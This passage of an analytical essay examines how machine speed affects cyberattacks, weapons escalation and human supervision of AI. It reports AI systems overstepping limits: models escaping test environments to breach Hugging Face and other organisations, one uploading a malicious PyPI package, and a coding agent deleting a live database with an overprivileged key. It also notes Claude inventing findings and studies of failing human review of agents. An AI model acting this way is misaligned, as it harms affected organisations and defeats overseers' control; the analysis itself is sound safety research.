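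Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, develop an exploit and explore the network behind it, while an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort the contents of a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

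Claude therefore worked for roughly 20 to 30 minutes for every minute of the operator's time. One person could in principle keep 20 intrusions going at once, which is an advantage in throughput. None of these tasks was as fast as the actions of a trading program or even a StarCraft player.

At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this a day later. Ordinary scanning programs have long sent requests faster than a person can type. The bigger change was that software also interpreted the answers and chose the next step, work that previously required a skilled person.

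Claude also made mistakes, which slowed the attackers down because they had to check its results. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. It could observe only the use of its own models. It also sells Claude to defenders and ends its account by recommending AI for defence, so it has an interest in how much people think has changed.

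A more recent case involved a suspected criminal rather than a state. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. In under six hours, the agents compromised thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and solved technical problems without an operator. A company that reviews its security alerts only in the morning could have missed the whole operation if it ran overnight.

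### More skill or more speed?

A better model can carry out attacks that earlier models couldn't, or it can do the same work faster and more cheaply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) helps separate these effects. It reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

The evidence of greater skill is strongest for developing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Earlier models could rarely use a known flaw to run arbitrary code on the target, but Mythos Preview often could. These tests mostly count successes rather than time them, so the result has little to do with speed.

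It is less clear whether Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported among 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that searched their own software, so the increase may be mainly due to more searching. An older model with the same budget might also have found many of these flaws.

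The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This result suggests that the earlier tools had left little for Mythos Preview to find, though curl is only one program and is unusually well checked.

Greater skill can still save time indirectly. Mythos Preview can often confirm that a suspected flaw is real by building a working exploit, so the scarce experts who check such flaws waste less time on false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

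British government tests support the finding about skill. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Quinn, the model got through vulnerable networks much faster than a person would, but the researchers couldn't determine whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Reaction speed would matter most in defended networks, because they have people and programs that respond to intruders.

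### Machines that repair software

Defenders can also automate the search for flaws, as well as the repairs. DARPA first tested this on a large scale in its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. Automatic systems attacked one another's programs and repaired their own on an operating system built for the contest. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams at the hacking conference DEF CON and finished last. Like the StarCraft bots of 2017, it acted very fast but lost to experts who made better decisions.

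DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, left out the attacks on opponents and used real open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final. Systems from seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them modelled on old ones. Most teams combined language models with *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it fail.

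Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws.

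DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof that a flaw exists or a correct judgement of someone else's bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. A single system might do the work for less, since several teams could spend money on the same flaw. Even $6,600 would be cheap for fixing a dangerous flaw, because companies sometimes pay outsiders hundreds of thousands of dollars just to report one.

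The rules also rewarded speed. A patch earned six points if submitted immediately and three if submitted at the last minute. The penalty for inaccuracy was much smaller than the penalty for lateness, and a team with half its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its score for that challenge. A software company can't treat errors so lightly, because a bad patch could stop thousands of customers from working.

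### Why installing fixes stays slow

Writing the patch is only the start of a repair. The software's maker has to check that it doesn't break anything else. Each organisation that uses the software then has to find out which of its computers run it, test the patch with its other programs and choose when to restart the computers. A hospital can't restart a scanner in the middle of an examination, and a factory may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

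The danger of skipping these checks became clear on 19 July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but automatic distribution, which normally saves time, had already spread it around the world. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

Waiting to install a patch is also dangerous, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the maker fixed. If AI speeds up this comparison, a patch will protect those who install it at once but put everyone else at greater risk.

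Defenders also have more flaws to fix. In Verizon's data, the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier. The Center for Internet Security argues that the capacity to repair them has not grown, and that the backlog has forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including curl's. If 150 flaws arrive each month and staff can deal with 100, the backlog grows by 50 a month, even if a machine writes every patch in 45 minutes.

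Attackers need only one flaw they can exploit, and a failed attempt usually does them little harm, so they can use a fast but unreliable tool. Defenders have to repair every serious flaw without breaking the systems they protect. This is the main reason to expect the same increase in speed to help attackers more in the short run.

Defenders may gain more from machine speed in the long run. They can search their code for flaws before they release it, and a flaw removed then never needs a patch. Companies that run software on their own servers can also update it for all their users at once. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Fortune (2026) that he expects AI to make people safer from routine attacks over the long term, but that "untold trillions" of lines of existing code are at risk in the meantime. His optimism seems reasonable for new software, but it applies much less to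 old equipment that nobody updates.

### How long intruding models went unnoticed

Detection can also be slow, as several accidents in 2026 showed. In each, AI models being tested on their hacking skills entered the systems of real organisations.

The most serious case began on 9 July, when OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were in its systems for about two and a half days and carried out more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. That is an average of about one action every 12 seconds, a pace a person could keep up for a while but not for two days without sleep.

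Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models sorting the company's security alerts were the first to flag the intrusion, much of which happened over a weekend. The company has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the intruders gained at least as much from a slow human response as from their own speed.

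Hugging Face then used AI agents to investigate. They reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. Commercial models had at first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so the company had to switch to an open model on its own computers. OpenAI's models weren't restricted in this way, because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.

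OpenAI (2026) reports that its own security team also noticed the unusual activity. But Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI publicly identified its models as the attackers only five days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

Other intrusions went unnoticed for much longer. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the two victims Anthropic had reached had not detected anything. In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

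Speed made little difference in most of these cases. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in the three incidents found in July the models relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. A model working ten times more slowly would have finished in about two weeks at most, still long before anyone noticed.

The exception was a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. PyPI's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, far sooner than people discovered any of the other intrusions. But 15 computers had already downloaded and run it. One of them was a security company's automatic scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems.

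## Does the speed of weapons raise the risk of accidental war?

Some weapons already fire automatically because people are too slow. An anti-tank rocket launched from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second hits its target in a third of a second, which is less time than an average adult needs to tell one letter from another. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles therefore shoot at incoming rockets without waiting for the crew. Fukuda's 2020 analysis for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation groups Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships, with these systems. A ship's crew can let such a system respond by itself or keep a human "on the loop", meaning that a person watches and can intervene.

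An automatic weapon can start a conflict by accident if it hits the wrong target before anyone has checked, or if it and a rival's weapons begin reacting to each other. Nobody has publicly documented a war that began either way. But official investigations have described several cases of fast weapons firing at the wrong aircraft, the best known involving the US Army's Patriot system.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

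Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptor missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it was used mainly against short-range ballistic missiles. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic.

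Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), as the jet began to descend, its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at the Patriot crew. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, including many that Iraq didn't have. The battery sent a radio signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

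Several safeguards could have prevented this, but they all failed:

- The Tornado's encrypted identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit may have given no warning of it.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
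- The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, and had little practice in identifying false alarms.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. The crew had time to react, since a minute is more than a hundred times as long as a person needs for a simple choice, but they had too little time and equipment to find out whether the computer was right.

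On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the battery was itself the target. The three matching identifications made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

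That confidence would have been reasonable if the three had judged independently. Two independent observers who each misidentify one aircraft in 1,000 will both misidentify the same aircraft only once in a million. But two batteries that use the same software to track the same flight path are likely to make the same mistake, so the second report may add almost no information. The same problem would affect any group of automatic weapons that share a classifier.

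### Why a reliable system shot down friends

Patriot made few mistakes for the number of aircraft around it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and US batteries fired on two of them, or about one in 20,000. However, they engaged only nine enemy missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, therefore counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements:

share of engagements that were mistakes = 2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

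If Iraq had fired 900 missiles on the right trajectories instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements. The Defense Science Board similarly thought a largely automatic system suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky with over 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, writes that operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers didn't fully correct the problem and operators' training didn't mention it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to track aircraft. According to Hawley, Army investigators concluded that the crews had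 too little training to be trusted with such a deadly weapon.

The automation also saved lives. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* says Patriot destroyed all nine missiles it engaged, although the Defense Science Board called the ninth only a probable success. A crew that checked every target by hand might have spared the two jets but let some of the missiles through.

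A more recent case shows that people can take much longer to decide to stop firing than to decide to fire. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an enemy missile, and both crew members ejected safely. A missile passed within about 100 feet of a second jet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Navy investigators blamed, among other things, a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group (The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings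 Released (Updated)*).

### How a "flash war" could start

None of these shootdowns led to wider fighting, because the victims were on the same side as the shooters and soon learned what had happened. Even so, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery in 2003 after mistaking it for an enemy one. If the shooters and victims had been rivals, both with automatic weapons, the outcome could have been much worse.

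Paul Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018), and Michael Horowitz, in *When Speed Kills* (2019), developed this worry into a broader argument about how a war could begin. People often call the result a *flash war*, after the flash crash of 2010. The argument has five steps:

1. The side that decides faster has an advantage in battle, so militaries let machines make some decisions.
2. A rival that still requires a person to approve each action fears falling behind, so it delegates too.
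3. Each side keeps its software secret, so nobody can test how the two sides' systems will behave when they meet.
4. During a crisis, one system misreads an event or does something unexpected, and the other responds automatically.
5. The fighting spreads to more units before political leaders understand how it started.

Two governments could go through all five steps without either wanting a war. The second step resembles the speed race between trading firms. Scharre also points out that a stock exchange can halt trading and cancel absurd trades, while two countries at war have no referee who can pause the fighting. Both sides have to order a ceasefire, and each has to believe that the other will obey it.

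As with trading programs, though, a clash escalates only if each response tends to provoke a stronger one. An automatic defence that shoots only at incoming missiles gives the other side little to respond to, unless it hits an aircraft by mistake. A system that also fires back at the launcher is much more likely to contribute to escalation.

Physical weapons also take time to travel. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres, however quickly a computer launched it. Twenty minutes is a short time for a government to understand a crisis, but long enough for a commander to stop further launches. Fukuda uses a classification from the research organisation RAND to show which systems leave more time than others:

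| | Decides at machine speed | Slow enough to work with people |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | Automatic cyber and electronic defence | Advice to commanders |
| Moves or fires | Missile defence, vehicle protection | Loitering drones, decoys, automated supply |

Fukuda expects the systems in the bottom right of the table to become the most common. If so, most autonomous weapons will act slowly enough for people to supervise at least some of their decisions. A literal flash war is most plausible in cyber and electronic warfare, or between forces that are already very close to each other.

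Some strategists see a benefit in weapons that nobody can call off. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a naval blockade by unmanned ships that attack anything crossing a set line. The threat is more credible because an attacker can't hope that the defender will back down. Sacks argues that this is stable only if the weapons behave predictably and the attacker knows it. If neither condition holds, both sides are guessing what the machines will do. A country would find it hard to prove that its weapons are predictable without revealing how they work, so this stability may be rare.

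### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the best-known attempt to explore these ideas in a game. Human players represented China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all of them had AI and autonomous weapons. According to Fukuda, the game went roughly as follows:

- The United States launched a cyber attack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, with little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings, and China only watched.
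- On the advice of its AI, China blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The American players were baffled, and the blockade failed.
- China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
- Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, causing the first deaths.
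- China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew after some losses. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring, but she recalls that the game changed after the first human deaths.

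RAND also noticed that Japan and the United States mostly let people decide and put machines in danger, while China more often let machines decide and put people in danger. RAND considered China's approach riskier because machines could make unexpected decisions and any losses were more likely to be human. However, the more cautious approach left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves.

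This is weak evidence about speed. In Fukuda's account, most of the turning points came from misunderstanding or a greater willingness to attack uncrewed targets. Japanese and American players decided to sink the submarine, and nothing in the account suggests they had only seconds to decide. The fully autonomous missile defences, the fastest weapons mentioned, provoked no response when the players first switched them on.

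A single game also can't show how likely any of this is. Different players might have ignored the destroyer, and people had to imagine how the machines would behave. RAND called its report exploratory and recommended further games. The same limits apply to James Johnson's *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare* (2024), which uses fictional scenarios to show how a small US–Chinese clash near Taiwan might lead to nuclear war. Such scenarios can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, but the writer chooses every step, so they can't show how likely that route is.

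### An experiment that found little difference

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, questions whether flash wars are likely. In 2023, CSIS ran two crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players led an invented nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with another nuclear power. CSIS randomly split them into two groups, one that knew the extent of the rival's AI and one that knew only that the rival had some. The rival's moves followed a script that became more violent in each of three rounds.

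In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24, which included diplomatic messages, economic pressure and military deployments. The groups did not differ significantly in how forceful their choices were or in their estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. In both groups, over 60% of players combined several kinds of response, and none relied on military force alone.

The one significant difference came in the third round, when players who didn't know the extent of the rival's AI chose a more aggressive military response to its large conventional attack. They hoped a stronger blow would make up for what they didn't know. This supports the third step of the flash-war argument, because secrecy about software made people more willing to escalate, although the machines' speed played no part.

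The lack of other differences offers limited reassurance. With 29 players in two groups, an experiment can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as 25% of one group making a choice and 75% of the other. The rival had AI in both groups, so the games didn't compare a crisis involving AI with one without it. More importantly, people made all of the players' decisions and the rival followed a script that never reacted to them, so two automatic systems could not have provoked each other.

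CSIS also argues that no senior leader is likely to hand over all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. That is probably true, but a flash war would not require it. The Patriot batteries killed allied airmen even though they were authorized only to defend themselves and nearby troops.

Another of its arguments is that an AI trained on past events would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. This would be true of a program that learned and used how common each event is. Patriot did nearly the opposite when it classified a jet as a type of missile that was far less common in that sky than friendly aircraft. Whether software identifies attacks too readily depends on how its designers weigh a missed attack against a false alarm, and designers of air defences have good reason to fear a missed attack more.

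Leaders can also decide not to use the fastest weapons where escalation would be most dangerous. Harvard's Belfer Center expects US policymakers to avoid fully autonomous weapons in response to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation. This forecast is plausible for the start of a crisis but harder to rely on once one side is losing.

### Nuclear weapons and the time to decide

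The most serious worry is that a fast conventional war could become nuclear. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how a government that fears losing within hours might prepare to launch its nuclear missiles as soon as it receives a warning, or authorize local commanders in advance to launch them. Either step would leave less time to discover that an alarm is false.

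But Horowitz now thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether countries trust their *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack. A country with missile submarines that an enemy can't find doesn't have to act on a warning. It can wait until it is certain it is under attack, even if that means waiting until the first warheads have landed. It gains little from a faster launch decision, so it has little reason to let a machine make one. Countries that doubt their forces would survive, which Horowitz suggests might include North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, have a stronger reason to automate the decision.

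AI could weaken that trust by improving perception. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that participants in RAND workshops concluded that even a modest improvement in combining data on enemy missiles could make a country feel much less secure. Horowitz is sceptical that such tracking would be good enough for an attack. A truck carrying a missile can drive 20 kilometres in half an hour, so an attacker would have to follow every truck continuously and update its weapons' targets in flight. Finding submarines would need a huge number of sensors with better batteries and communications. A country might still take dangerous precautions if it merely believed that its rival could do these things.

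Faster machines can also give people more time. The time leaders have to decide is roughly

time to decide = missile flight time − time to detect and confirm − time to carry out an order

Faster detection can give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detecting and confirming it takes 10, and carrying out an order takes 5. Leaders then have 15 minutes to decide. If software halves the time needed to detect and confirm the missile, they have 20. If the missile is launched from closer and arrives in 15 minutes, the same improvement gives them five minutes instead of none. Fast defences can also reduce the pressure to act quickly. A captain who trusts the ship to shoot down an incoming missile has less need to attack the launcher first. However, a defence that could stop most of a rival's nuclear missiles would threaten the rival's ability to retaliate after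 an attack, which might make the rival less willing to wait before launching.

These benefits depend on the warning being right. Developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks because there have been no large nuclear attacks, and Horowitz notes that this makes errors more likely. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when people trust a new system more than its performance justifies.

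The false alarm of 26 September 1983 shows how slower human judgement can catch a machine's error. Scharre opens his book with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Tension was high because the Soviet military had shot down a commercial airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov doubted that a real first strike would consist of only five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. He correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

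Petrov and the Patriot crew both had minutes at most to respond to a computer warning of an attack. Petrov knew how a country would probably begin a nuclear war, which the satellites did not measure. The Patriot crew had trained to trust their system, had no clear view of the air traffic around them, and believed that they would die if they waited. Petrov's story doesn't prove that people are generally better than machines at judging such warnings, since another officer might have reported an attack. But if the satellites' warning had triggered a launch automatically, nobody would have had a chance to reconsider.

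The Soviet Union also built a partly automatic system for retaliation, called Perimeter. According to most accounts that Horowitz cites, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff. This may have reduced the pressure to launch early, because leaders who expected retaliation even after their own deaths could wait for better evidence. But the system also created a new way for a technical fault to cause a catastrophe. Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely.

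### Weapons and rules in 2026

Militaries continue to hand more tasks to machines. In 2021 a UN panel reported that drones used in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not confirm that any had killed someone this way. In Ukraine, some drones can follow a target on their own after a person chooses it, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. The US Secretary of War has called for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

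US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. A Pentagon directive from 2012, updated in 2023, requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and what is appropriate depends on the weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement. The group accepts that autonomy is useful when decisions must be fast or communications fail, but argues that these are also the conditions in which AI is most fragile and operators are most likely to trust it too much. The Tornado case fits this argument, since the crew was short of both time and communications.

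Countries have also discussed autonomous weapons for years under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Fukuda doubted in 2020 that the talks would produce effective rules, partly because much of the technology is civilian software, which inspectors can't count the way they count missiles. Sixty countries have endorsed a legally non-binding, US-led declaration on responsible military AI.

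Governments have agreed more readily on nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use them, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Horowitz's list of such commitments doesn't include Russia, which has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The promises also don't cover automatic conventional weapons, with which a flash war would probably start.

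Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement to prevent accidents between their navies. Countries would share information about the systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents. This could help convince a government that an unexpected attack was a malfunction, which is otherwise very hard to prove.

Simple rules about distance could help too. If two drones approach each other at a combined 200 metres per second, a rule that makes them turn away at two kilometres leaves ten seconds to avoid a collision, compared with one second if the rule is set at 200 metres. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a wargame by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution that examined safety rules for unmanned ships and aircraft. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules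 even if China refused, because the rules would still reduce the risk of accidents.

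## Can people supervise a machine that acts faster than they do?

To stop a machine from doing harm, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide what to do, and act. An intervention succeeds only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

A faster machine leaves people less time to intervene. Putting a stop button within reach shortens only the time they take to act, which is often a small part of the total time they need to respond, as it was for the Patriot crews of 2003.

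When a human is *in the loop*, the machine waits for approval before each action, so a slow supervisor only delays it. When a human is *on the loop*, the machine carries on unless the person intervenes, and a slow supervisor may act too late to prevent deaths. Keeping a human in the loop is safer in principle but gives up most of the machine's speed. It also fails as a safeguard if the supervisor begins to approve actions without reading them.

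### How long drivers take to resume control

Researchers have often timed how long drivers supervising partly automated cars take to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

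Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond, about five times as long as people needed to identify a letter and press a button in the laboratory. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 82 metres in that time. Average times in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest experiment, drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

The table shows how much longer drivers took under various conditions, based on studies that compared two conditions directly. The figures for closed eyes, visual warnings and traffic come from five or fewer studies each.

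| Condition | Compared with | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Warning by sight only | Warning by sound or vibration | 1.41 s |
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | No handheld device | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Staying alert | 1.19 s |
| First take-over | Second take-over | 1.00 s |
| No warning | Warning | 0.58 s |
| Other traffic | No traffic | 0.49 s |

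A slow take-over isn't necessarily a bad one, because drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors and adjust their position. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but drove better afterwards. According to that review, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds. Other studies found that drivers under time pressure sometimes responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering too hard.

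A driver can grab the wheel within three seconds without knowing whether the next lane is free, so regaining control does not mean understanding the situation. Zhang and colleagues measured only how quickly drivers took over, and they warn that a short takeover time can itself be a sign of danger.

The average take-over time probably makes drivers look more reliable than they are. Many participants practised several take-overs in one session, and the averages leave out people who never responded. Crashes also depend more on the slowest drivers, such as someone who has fallen asleep, than on the average driver. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, where people may respond less urgently because they are in no real danger.

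### Losing track while automation works

Watching for rare events is hard even when people have nothing else to do. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report each double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

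A supervisor who stays alert can still lose track of the situation. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested people who made navigation decisions with an automated adviser that later failed. Those who had relied on full automation then took longer to decide for themselves. They had noticed the relevant facts about as well as people working by hand, but understood less of what they meant.

These findings suggest that more reliable automation can make supervision harder. Someone supervising a machine that fails once in ten hours gets regular practice at noticing and correcting failures, while someone supervising a machine that fails once in ten years may never have seen a failure and has good reason not to expect one in the next hour. The more reliable machine may well be safer overall because it fails less often, but a larger share of its failures will probably go uncorrected.

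### Reviewing a software agent's actions

Many software agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, and they can't continue until the user answers. This wait should make their speed harmless, but users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

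Anthropic tested human supervision by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more requests.

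The testers worked in a test environment on someone else's code, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that people review badly, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. But these weaknesses can't easily explain such an extreme result, and the drop over a session looks much like the one Mackworth found.

Fatigue is one likely cause. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points to another: people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they learn its decision before making their own. Users are also trying to finish their own work while they supervise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, suggests that users may keep approving more out of habit or a need to get on with their work than because they trust the system more.

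Users also can't judge some requests for approval from the information shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run a program's setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

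If the agent doesn't wait for approval, the supervisor also has to keep up with it. The share of actions that people can review is

share reviewed = number of reviewers × 60 / (actions per minute × seconds per review)

If an agent takes 60 actions a minute and its one reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, the reviewer can read only two a minute, so 29 of every 30 actions go ahead unread. Over eight hours without a break, the reviewer reads 960 of the agent's 28,800 actions. Reviewing everything would take 30 people. If the agent instead had to wait for one reviewer to read each action, an hour of its work would take 30 hours.

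Some agents are slower. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face averaged one action every 12 seconds, so a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action could read two in five. Many actions are also trivial, and a reviewer could skip those or read a summary. But an action that looks trivial alone can be harmful as part of a sequence, and a reviewer would need more than 30 seconds to notice that.

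### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its attached backups with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. The outage lasted 30 hours.

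Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of how an AI agent deleted a database without being told to. The agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, and used an access key on the user's computer that gave it far more power than the task required. A person who deleted the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion requests from software took effect immediately and could not be undone.

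The agent's speed mattered less than the headline suggests. An agent ten times slower would have taken a minute and a half, and Crane would still have needed to be watching at the right moment to stop it. Once the agent had sent the request, even an instant reaction would have been too late. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full.

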